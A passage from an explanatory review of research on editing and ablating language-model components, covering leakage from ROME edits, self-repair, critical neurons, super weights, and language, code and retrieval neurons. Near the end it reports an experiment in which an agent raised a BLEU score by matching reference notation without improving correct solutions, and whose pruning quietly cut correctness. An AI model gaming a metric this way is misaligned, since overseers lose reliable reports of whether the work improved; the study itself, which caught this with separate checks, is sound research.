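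Ma and colleagues mainly try to explain why later edits should do more harm than earlier ones. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest. In Llama-2-7b, the condition number of the edited matrix rose steeply over a run of edits, because the largest stretch grew while the smallest barely changed. Ma and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the key's old value, and this limit rises with the condition number.

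An upper limit is a weak prediction because the actual disturbance can be far below it. In ROME's formula, the ratio r(k) depends on C and the keys. The layers before the edited matrix determine both, so r(k) stays constant throughout a run, however distorted the matrix becomes. If later edits shift unrelated outputs more, it must be because the edit vectors have grown.

The edited matrix does grow. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tracked the L1 norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size, during a run of edits to GPT-2 XL. It rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. ROME's accumulated edits must therefore be at least three times as large as the original matrix. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli found in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) that ROME's released code used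 two different keys in the update formula, and this fault may account for part of the increase. Aligned and independent shifts both enlarge the matrix, so the norm can't be used to distinguish them. But changes of this size are well outside the range in which Ma and colleagues' limit applies, because their proof treats each edit as a small disturbance.

### Superposition and shared neurons

Whether two keys interfere depends on the angle between them after whitening, a rescaling that makes every direction equally common. At 90 degrees, there is no leakage. In the two-neuron example, whitening with C = diag(4, 1) halves the first coordinate, so the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) become (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0). The angle between them widens from 37 to 56 degrees, so some leakage remains.

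A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. In GPT-2 XL, the keys at each layer have 6,400 dimensions, one per neuron, and the model presumably needs to represent far more features (properties of the text, such as being in French) than that. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. The overlaps can be small. Two random directions in 6,400 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.0125, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A model can therefore represent many extra features with only slight interference between them. The ratios that Hu and colleagues measured are consistent with this, since they were mostly near zero but rarely exactly zero.

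Features in superposition have to share neurons, so ablating a neuron to remove one feature can damage others. Suppose two neurons carry three features. Feature A activates only neuron 1, feature C only neuron 2, and feature B both equally, so its direction is (0.71, 0.71). Later layers detect a feature by how far the activations extend along its direction. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes A entirely and leaves C intact, but it also cuts the signal for B from 1 to about 0.5, because only neuron 2's contribution of 0.71 × 0.71 remains. A researcher who had identified neuron 1 as "the A neuron" would see an unexplained loss in whatever depends on B.

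Zeroing a neuron is equivalent to deleting one column of W, which changes the output on every text by the neuron's activation times that column. Unlike an edit, it also has no term like C to limit the effect on common keys, so no other weights change to compensate. Since a typical input activates many of a layer's neurons at once, deleting one neuron should change the output at least slightly on a large share of text.

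Side effects like these don't prove that a model uses superposition. Superposition makes it unavoidable that features share neurons, but they can also share neurons without it. For example, a network with two features and two neurons could spread each feature over both neurons, and ablating either neuron would then harm both features. Hu and colleagues measured overlap between the keys of whole subjects, so their results also provide little evidence about which neurons the subjects share or what ablating one would do.

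### When the predicted damage is zero

The formulas allow an edit with no collateral damage. If the weight change multiplied by every key that matters gives zero, the outputs for those keys stay the same, however many such edits follow. In the two-neuron example, suppose (1, 0) is the only key that needs protecting. An update that depends only on the second neuron leaves the output for that key unchanged. It can still store the new fact because the second coordinate of k∗ = (0.8, 0.6) is not zero. The update has to scale that coordinate by 1/0.6, which raises leakage onto (0, 1) to 167%, but the example assumes that (0, 1) doesn't need protecting.

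Such an update exists only if k∗ has a component in a direction that no protected key uses. Otherwise, k∗ is a linear combination of protected keys, so fixing their outputs also fixes the output for k∗. Ordinary text probably produces keys with at least a small component in every direction, so an editor has to treat directions that keys hardly use as free, which brings back a little leakage. AlphaEdit, the editing method examined in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), is based on this idea.

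### Later layers

A shift in one matrix's output does not necessarily produce a wrong answer. Later layers are nonlinear, so a small shift may vanish, or it may push a neuron or an attention pattern over a threshold and grow. The leakage ratio can rank facts by how exposed they are to an edit, but it can't predict which answers will change.

Later layers may also counteract what an earlier layer writes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers wrote partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. If both vectors have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further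 apart showed no opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared later. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

Some of the shift from an edit or ablation may therefore disappear within one layer, at least in those five families. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern. Much of the early work on editing used GPT-2, so its results may not carry over to newer models in this respect.

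### Self-repair

Models can also compensate for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance, both based on the logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls after resample ablation of the layer, when all later layers can change their outputs in response.

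For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information they use. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, another attention layer a little further on often contributed more, as if to compensate. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards having backups.

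In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the effect of ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, using models from several families. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found such repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, repair could be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on the next, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. In other cases, later components did worse without the head, and the logit fell by more than the head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not study it, although it is the more worrying case for collateral damage.

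Some self-repair is a by-product of the architecture. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger, including whatever supports the right answer. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B seemed to be repaired, although only this division comes after them. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to it, but warn that the figure is rough. How often the stream shrinks also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zeroing it shrank the stream every time and resampling it did so 91% of the time.

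In another mechanism, ablating a head also removes a later neuron's correction to its output. If the head adds 1.0 to a logit and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also eliminates the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons accounted for much of this effect on any given token, but they differed between texts. Among the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined for one head, no single neuron was one of the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16%.

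Self-repair can therefore hide what a component does. A head that supplies most of an answer may look unimportant when ablated because a backup takes over, and the backup may look unimportant because it contributes nothing while the first head works. Suppose the first head supplies 0.5 of the output and the backup can replace 0.3 of that. Ablating the first head reduces the output by 0.2, ablating the backup alone changes nothing, and ablating both reduces the output by 0.5. Adding the two single-ablation results would predict a reduction of only 0.2. Pruning many heads based on such tests may therefore do much more damage than expected.

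Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is manageable when the aim is only to find the important components, because a few matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. Components of borderline importance are easier to misjudge. When the aim is only to measure how much one ablation harms the model, self-repair isn't a measurement error, because the ablated model keeps the ability, at least on the texts where the repair works.

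Both studies switched components off while the model ran rather than rewriting its weights, so they don't show whether later layers repair the leakage from an edit in the same way. An edited matrix still produces a strong but different signal, so a backup that responds to a missing signal might never activate.

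## Searches for the components whose loss does most damage

Researchers also study damage by removing components without targeting a particular behaviour and recording which removals reduce performance. In most models tested this way, removing nearly any single component has almost no effect, but removing a particular handful ruins the model's performance across tasks.

### Attention heads

Two groups tested attention heads like this in 2019, both working mainly with translation models, which have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed each of the 96 encoder heads of an English-to-French model in turn. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which rates overlap with human translations out of 100. Only 8 of the removals changed the score by a statistically significant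 amount, 4 of them raised it, and none lowered it by more than 0.53 points.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" also tested reducing a single layer to its best head. In most layers this barely lowered performance, but in the last layer through which the decoder attends to the source sentence, it lowered the translation score by 13.56 BLEU points. When heads were removed from across the model, least important first, the translation model could lose 20% of its heads and a version of BERT 40% before scores fell sharply. Many heads can therefore be removed individually but not all together, as one would expect if some heads can compensate for the loss of others.

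Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The heads that survived longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. However, they put an adjustable gate on each head and kept training the encoder while a penalty closed the gates, so the surviving heads had time to take over the functions of the others. Their result therefore indicates how many heads the task needs, but not how much a finished model loses when someone switches 38 heads off.

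Later work supports the finding that many attention heads are redundant. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites both studies as evidence of this redundancy, and *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reproduces the pattern in a simplified model of attention, where pruning can leave roughly one head per hidden feature of the data. But the 2019 experiments scored each model only on the task it had been trained for, so they don't show how pruning would affect the much wider range of abilities in a general-purpose language model.

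### Critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would wreck a model. They ran a 30-token passage from Wikipedia through the model once unaltered and 100 more times with random noise added to the token vectors, and ranked neurons by the average absolute change in their activations. They then zeroed the top neuron, the top two, the top three, and so on until perplexity on the passage had risen tenfold.

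They applied this to 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. These are some of the results on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.18 | 1.76 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
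| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |

The damaged Llama 3 has a perplexity of 3.86 million, which is worse than the roughly 128,000 that uniform guessing over its vocabulary would give. This means it puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. When asked for the capital of France, it printed a row of backslashes.

Model size does not predict how many neurons must be ablated to raise perplexity tenfold. The smallest and largest Qwen models each needed three, and the 32-billion-parameter one needed 45. Three of the 21 models did not collapse by the standard that Yang and colleagues used for edits, a perplexity above 1,000. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise instead, their search found no sufficient set in Qwen2.5-32B even among the top 1,000 neurons. The largest rise they report, up to 20 orders of magnitude, was in Gemma-7B.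 They attribute it to a 72-billion-parameter model, but perplexity in Qwen2.5-72B rose by a little over three orders of magnitude.

The search found the same neurons for every passage of at least ten tokens, including passages in French, German, Chinese and Spanish. Fine-tuning didn't change which neurons it found either. Ablating the same seven neurons that it found in Llama-3.3-70B also wrecked the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

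The damage can occur suddenly as critical neurons are removed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has three such neurons. With the first removed, the model still gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 as the capital of France. With the first two removed, the probability was 0.46, and "Paris" was still the top answer. With all three removed, the probability fell to 0.000005 and "Paris" dropped to 30,698th place.

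To check whether the last neuron alone caused the damage, Qin and colleagues zeroed every subset of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Perplexity rose from 17.9 in the intact model to at most 18.5 with any one neuron zeroed, at most 24.9 with any three zeroed, and 1.59 million with all four zeroed. Adding up the four single-neuron effects would have predicted about 19.6. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, so in these two models any one of the critical neurons can keep the model working when the others are zeroed. Nobody has shown this for the larger sets, such as the 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, some of which may be included only because they ranked above the ones that mattered.

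### What they counted as a neuron

Qin and colleagues put the number of neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model at over 1.1 billion, hence their headline of "3 out of 1.1 billion". Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with 29,568 MLP hidden units each, or about 2.4 million in total, so the figure can't be a count of hidden units. Counting every output of every weight matrix in those layers gives only about 7 million. Reaching 1.1 billion would require counting each output more than 150 times, perhaps once for each token of some text. Their formal definition identifies a neuron only by its layer and an index, so it doesn't explain the count.

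Most of the critical neurons are in the down_proj component, the MLP's output matrix. The paper treats the gate and input matrices as separate components with their own neurons, so a "neuron" is almost certainly one output of a matrix. Zeroing a down_proj neuron would then remove one coordinate of the vector that the MLP block adds to the residual stream. In terms of weights, this deletes a row of the output matrix, whereas ablating a hidden unit deletes a column.

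Qwen2.5-72B has 655,360 such coordinates across its layers. Three of them make up about 1 in 218,000, over a thousand times the share Qin and colleagues report. Each coordinate depends on 29,568 weights, so three "neurons" involve nearly 90,000 weights.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight, which they call a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. According to Apple's summary of the work, deleting thousands of other unusually large weights from Llama-7B, including some larger than the super weight, did only marginal harm.

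Yu and colleagues find these weights from the activations on a single prompt. Each output of the matrix is a sum over hidden units of weight times activation, so if one hidden unit and one output both have an enormous value, the weight that connects them is the likely cause. In Llama-7B this is the weight in layer 2 that connects hidden unit 7,003 to output 3,968. The spike it produces stays in the residual stream through the later layers, at the same size and position whatever the prompt. Without the spike, common function words become much more likely and words that carry meaning become less likely.

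Critical neurons and super weights may be largely the same. Both are mostly in the output matrices of MLP blocks, and deleting a row of such a matrix deletes any super weight in that row. Apple lists four super weights for OLMo-7B, in four different layers, and all four write to coordinate 269 of the residual stream. Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are not just numerical outliers, because the collapse was the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. That rules out rounding errors, but the activations could still be exceptionally large and the model could still depend on their size.

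One of Qin and colleagues' own tests suggests that normalisation contributes to the collapse. Reversing the sign of the seven critical activations in Llama-3.3-70B raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 26, whereas setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million. A transformer layer divides the residual stream by its overall size before using it, so a huge coordinate of either sign keeps all the others small. Zeroing that coordinate removes this effect. Qin and colleagues also removed the normalisation from one layer at a time and found that the model still collapsed, but this is a weak test because the remaining layers still had theirs.

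If the spike is the same on every prompt, it carries no information about the text. Mean ablation, with the average taken separately at each token position, would leave the spike almost unchanged and should do little harm. The collapse would then be an extreme case of what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the damage comes from the replacement value. Pruning the weight would still damage the model, but that would not show that the model's knowledge of language is stored in that weight.

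Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the deletions in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). They deleted the weights at the published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In five other models they deleted the two largest weights instead, and this had no effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, yet deleting them did no harm, so size alone doesn't identify a super weight.

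They conclude that the phenomenon doesn't extend to all language models. Their evidence is weak, because they didn't look for activation spikes in the five models that survived. One of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, may have no single fatal weight, but Qin and colleagues raised its perplexity from 12 to 401 by zeroing 11 neurons.

The replication also shows that a model can stop producing sensible text without losing everything it knows. After the deletion, OLMo-7B had a perplexity of 42,024 but still scored 60.5% on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, compared with 73.3% before. The test only required the model to assign one option a higher probability than the others. When Qin and colleagues tested three damaged models of about 70 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, every score was zero, including on a four-option test where guessing would get 25%. Those models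 had to write out an answer in a set format, so the zeros show that they couldn't do that but not what else they had lost.

Changing these weights can be as harmful as deleting them. When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the 4,096 top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B, its ARC-Easy score fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised the score to 64.2%, though they ran that control only once. This matters for editing because ROME and MEMIT also rewrite output matrices. ROME probably doesn't touch most of the super weights on Apple's list, since most of them are in the first few layers and ROME edits a middle layer.

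### Models that also process images

Models that take images as well as text usually join a vision network to an existing language model. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) asked which part is more fragile. They zeroed neurons in two such models, in order of importance, while the models described pictures of ten kinds of objects.

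Lu and colleagues found that zeroing four outputs of the MLP output matrices in LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model raised perplexity from about 2 to over 10,000. Two of the four were in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32, and the same four had this effect for every kind of object. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. The vision network was far more robust. The researchers had to zero 17% to 30% of its neurons before the descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and even then the model wrote with nearly normal fluency.

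The other model, InstructBLIP, broke only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons, depending on the object. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that it is more robust than LLaVA. But they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient, so the difference could come from the ranking. InstructBLIP's language model is fine-tuned from Llama-7B, which breaks when it loses one particular weight, and Qin and colleagues found that fine-tuning leaves critical neurons in place. A better search might well break InstructBLIP by removing far fewer neurons. Lu and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee the smallest set.

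Similar concentrations appear in models that route each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in these models.

### Whether a localisation method could pick one by accident

All of these searches selected components by how much harm their removal does, so the results establish a worst case and can't be used to estimate what a model loses when someone ablates the components behind one behaviour. Someone who picked 20 of the 655,360 MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-72B at random would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of including any of the three critical ones, and ablating only one of those would probably do little damage.

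Removing larger random sets of neurons is more likely to damage small models. Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random neurons in the input matrices of Llama-3.2-1B in each of 100 trials. Perplexity averaged 113, compared with 17.9 for the intact model, and its standard deviation was 191, so some of the sets must have included important neurons.

Many localisation methods favour components with large activations or gradients, and the evidence is mixed on whether these scores identify critical components. In LLaVA, activation size alone was enough to identify them. But when Qin and colleagues zeroed the top 1,000 neurons by activation size in three models of about 70 billion parameters, and separately the top 1,000 by gradient, perplexity rose only modestly.

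In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss and reversing the sign, which gives a linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were set to zero. Deleting about 1,500 of the highest-scoring weights in Llama-3.2-3B, or one in two million, brought its scores on most of their coding, mathematics and common-sense tests close to zero. Choosing by the weight or the gradient alone did much less harm. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights was also ruinous, although by this estimate it should have reduced the loss. A score of this kind can therefore identify very important weights and still mispredict the effect of deleting them.

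The knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues also multiplies an activation by a gradient, so a hidden unit with a huge activation on every prompt could score highly for any fact. They filter out neurons that many facts share, which gives some protection, but someone who localised a single fact without this filter would have none.

Causal tracing should be safer, because restoring a component whose activation is the same in the clean and corrupted runs changes nothing, so the method doesn't count that component as important. Methods that look for attention heads are also at less risk. When Qin and colleagues zeroed the 1,000 most noise-sensitive attention neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity rose only from 13.5 to 14.8, although it rose from 18 to 109 in the smallest Qwen model.

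If a researcher tests only the target task, trial ablation can make a component that the whole model depends on look specific to that task. For example, ablating hidden unit 7,003 in layer 2 of Llama-7B would delete the super weight and ruin the model's arithmetic, which could suggest that the unit is specific to arithmetic. Measuring perplexity on unrelated text would reveal the mistake. Losing one narrow skill hardly changes that perplexity, but ablating any of the critical sets that Qin and colleagues found raised perplexity on WikiText-103 more than tenfold.

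## Removing the components behind one behaviour

Ablating the components that one behaviour depends on has side effects ranging from barely measurable to as large as the intended loss. Their measured size depends heavily on how separate the behaviour is from everything else the model does, and also on how thoroughly the ablation removes the behaviour and which other tasks researchers test.

### Facts and memorised text

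To erase a relation from BERT, Dai and colleagues zeroed the 20 neurons that their gradient attribution method identified most often across all the facts of that relation. BERT has 36,864 MLP neurons, so they removed about one in 1,800. They then measured perplexity on fill-in-the-blank prompts.

Perplexity on the targeted relation rose by between 37% (citizenship) and 141% (work location), while perplexity on the other relations rose by 1% to 10%. BERT hardly knew some of these facts to begin with, which weakens the apparent evidence of selectivity. A perplexity of 1,450 on birthplaces means that it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 0.07%, which fell to 0.03%. For citizenship, which BERT knew best, the probability fell only from 3.6% to 2.6%. Removing the 20 neurons weakened these relations without erasing them, and a more thorough ablation might have had larger side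 effects.

The figure for other relations is also an average over about 33 of them. Erasing the work-location relation raised their mean loss by roughly 0.1 nats. If each relation counted equally and the whole increase came from one of them, that relation's loss would have risen by about 3 nats, enough to cut the probability of its right answers more than twentyfold.

Dai and colleagues did not run a random control for erasure. Their closest comparison was a test on single facts, in which they zeroed a similar number of neurons chosen only for their large activations. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 1.5%, whereas zeroing the neurons chosen by attribution lowered it by 29%.

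*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* reports a similar result for grammar in GPT-2. Suppressing the neurons linked to singular verbs made those verbs much less probable but barely affected plural verbs. The effect was weaker in Llama-2, where each neuron has less influence.

A passage that a model can recite almost word for word is a narrower target than a relation. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared five ways of finding the neurons behind such a passage. They zeroed the neurons each method picked, gave the model the start of the passage and counted how many of the remaining tokens it got right. The best method, Hard Concrete, comes from research on pruning. Zeroing the 0.5% of neurons it picked in Pythia-6.9B (roughly 2,600) made the model forget 57.7% of the passage's tokens on average.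 But none of the five methods could erase one passage without impairing recall of others, because the neurons they picked also helped the model recite those passages.

The side effects might arise because the methods picked some wrong neurons. Chang and colleagues tested this by planting text in known neurons. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models whose training data was older. For each sentence, they trained only the output weights of a random subset of neurons until the model could recite it, then tested whether each method could find that subset. The five methods ranked in the same order as before, with Hard Concrete again the best. Hard Concrete's side effects are therefore harder to blame on poor localisation, although ordinary training may well spread a passage over neurons in a very different way.

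*Guess or Recall?* (2025) offers a reason for the overlap, citing evidence that certain phrases early in a passage trigger some of the later tokens and that the model fills the gaps between them with its general knowledge of language. If so, no set of neurons holds only that passage, and some of the 42.3% of tokens that survived in Pythia would be ones the model could guess, especially since Chang and colleagues used teacher forcing. However, *Guess or Recall?* also cites a 2025 experiment in which Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal switched off attention blocks in the highest layers and reduced word-for-word recall while preserving performance.

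A cleaner separation is possible when the model is trained for it. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers so that memorised examples relied on neurons reserved for them. Dropping those neurons cut accuracy on the memorised examples from 100% to 3% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* later tested this approach and others on language models, and found that most trade speed against effectiveness.

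### Languages

In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons behind each language by measuring how often each MLP neuron activates on Wikipedia text in seven languages. For example, a neuron that activates on 60% of French tokens but only 5% of tokens in the other languages is a French neuron. They kept the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one or two languages. In Llama-2-70B this gave about 23,000 neurons, with 5,000 to 6,200 for each language except English, which had 836. Those counts add up to 34,500, so many neurons belong to more than one language.

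They zeroed one language's neurons at a time and had the model answer everyday questions in six languages, with GPT-4 scoring the answers from 1 to 10. Some of the scores were:

| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
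| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Zeroing a language's neurons lowered that language's score by 1.39 points and the other languages' scores by 0.63, averaged over all six languages, while zeroing random neurons changed the average by less than 0.01. All 30 scores for untargeted languages fell. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score more (1.62 points) than the Spanish score (1.50), and zeroing the Japanese neurons did slightly more harm to Chinese than to Japanese. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, probably because the two languages share characters.

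They nevertheless describe the effect on other languages as negligible, based on perplexity in a smaller Llama-2. Perplexity in the 70B model also suggests that zeroing the French neurons does much harm only to French and Spanish. But the GPT-4 scores also fell by about 0.6 for Chinese and Indonesian and by 0.7 for Vietnamese, a kind of damage that perplexity tends to miss.

Their random control is weaker than it looks because random neurons are spread evenly over the layers, so most are in the middle. The language neurons are concentrated in the lowest and highest layers, with about 7,000 in the second layer alone and only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. Part of the harm to other languages could therefore come from removing so many neurons from the same few layers, whatever their function. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) uses a stricter design with two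 controls, one drawing random neurons from the same layers and the other from the whole model.

Work from 2025 suggests some sharing, but results differ on how much harm it does. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) separates neurons specific to one language from neurons that several languages share. Deactivating both kinds for one language raised that language's perplexity more than deactivating only the specific neurons, but had no significant effect on other languages. The proposed explanation is that a language shares neurons with many others but only a few with each, so none of the others loses much. This result again relies on perplexity.

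The model may also lose the ability to write in a language but still produce a sensible answer. After its Simplified Chinese neurons were zeroed, Llama-2-70B answered a question about climbing Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English, but it still described a climber's excitement at the summit. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes similar behaviour after deactivating 1,000 neurons that seem to convert the model's internal representation into the output language. Many of the outputs from one model, Aya Expanse 8B, were repetitive, but others answered the question sensibly in a related language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese, which a score for answers in Japanese would count as a complete failure.

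### Coding, toxicity and looping

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to remove a much broader ability, writing code. They scored each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation on code by its average on general text. They deleted the highest-scoring 2% of MLP neurons, recalculated the scores to allow for self-repair, and repeated this until no neurons were left.

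In OPT-6.7B, a model Meta released in 2022, pruning could lower accuracy at predicting code by about 35% while lowering accuracy on general text by 5%. When pruning lowered code accuracy by 80%, text accuracy fell by 20%. The initial pruning therefore removed about seven times as much code accuracy as text accuracy, but the further pruning removed only three times as much. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as one would expect if related skills share more neurons.

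The size of the pruned unit strongly affected how selective the damage was. Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned single "attention neurons", each of which is one coordinate of a head's output, and compared this with pruning whole heads. They measured selectivity as the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on text. In three models of about 1.3 billion parameters, this gap was 35 to 38 percentage points for attention neurons, 15 to 19 for whole heads, and 39 to 66 for MLP neurons. A head therefore seems to combine several functions, which can be partly separated by pruning only some of its neurons.

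A gap like this doesn't prove that the neurons were well chosen, because random pruning may also harm code and text at different rates. Pochinkov and Schoots used random pruning as a control. When they reversed the task and tried to keep code while removing general text, selecting by some of their attention scores did worse than random selection.

They also used the method to reduce toxic comments, scoring neurons on toxic and civil comments from news sites. Pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised perplexity from 18.0 to 18.5. Pruning 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama-2-7B cut toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero. Perplexity hardly changed, and the MMLU score fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. The starting rate of 1.5% was 15 comments in 1,000, all from one prompt, and they report no random control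 for toxicity.

Llama-2-7B collapsed when Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the same share again. Its MMLU score dropped to zero and its perplexity rose above 100,000. They suspect that the second step deleted critical neurons, whose large activations interact with normalisation. None of the collapsed model's outputs counted as toxic, so by that measure the pruning had still succeeded. Any ablation meant to remove an undesirable behaviour can have this problem, because a model that writes nonsense no longer shows the behaviour.

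By 2026, researchers were also using language models for this work. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which one model examined the weights of another, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to find out why it got stuck in loops while reasoning. The first model then rewrote the output weights of 64 neurons in each of two layers, or about 0.016% of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The experimenters searched for the change on one set of problems and tested it on another, and they also tested how well the model followed instructions. But they didn't try random changes of the same size, so any disturbance to those layers might have broken the loops.

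Koltcov and colleagues added that control to their own experiments, in which an agent edited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to raise its BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU measures how closely a written answer matches a reference. Changing at most 0.0084% of the weights raised the score by 24% to 32% on one type of equation and roughly doubled it on another. The share of correct solutions didn't change, because the edits had only brought the notation closer to the reference.

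The agent also looked for neurons it could delete without lowering BLEU. It removed 12.5% to 15% of the MLP neurons, and BLEU fell by at most 0.01 on either hidden test set. However, the largest of these deletions reduced the number of correct solutions. Koltcov and colleagues noticed this only because they checked correctness separately and withheld the results from the agent.

### Heads that copy from the prompt

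Some attention heads copy information from the prompt into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for these heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the head attended most strongly to that token in the hidden sentence when the model wrote it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence it copies in this way. Only 3% to 6% of heads in the models they studied scored above 0.1, and they called these retrieval heads.

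They then masked (switched off) the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on new hidden sentences. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did far less harm. The damaged models still wrote fluently but invented the missing information. For example, when the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, one model suggested going to the beach. With fewer heads masked, models often recovered part of the sentence, so the remaining heads can partly compensate for the masked ones.

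Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions they wrote about news articles too recent for it to have seen in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and correct answers, by 9.2% to 23.1%. Masking random heads had no significant effect.

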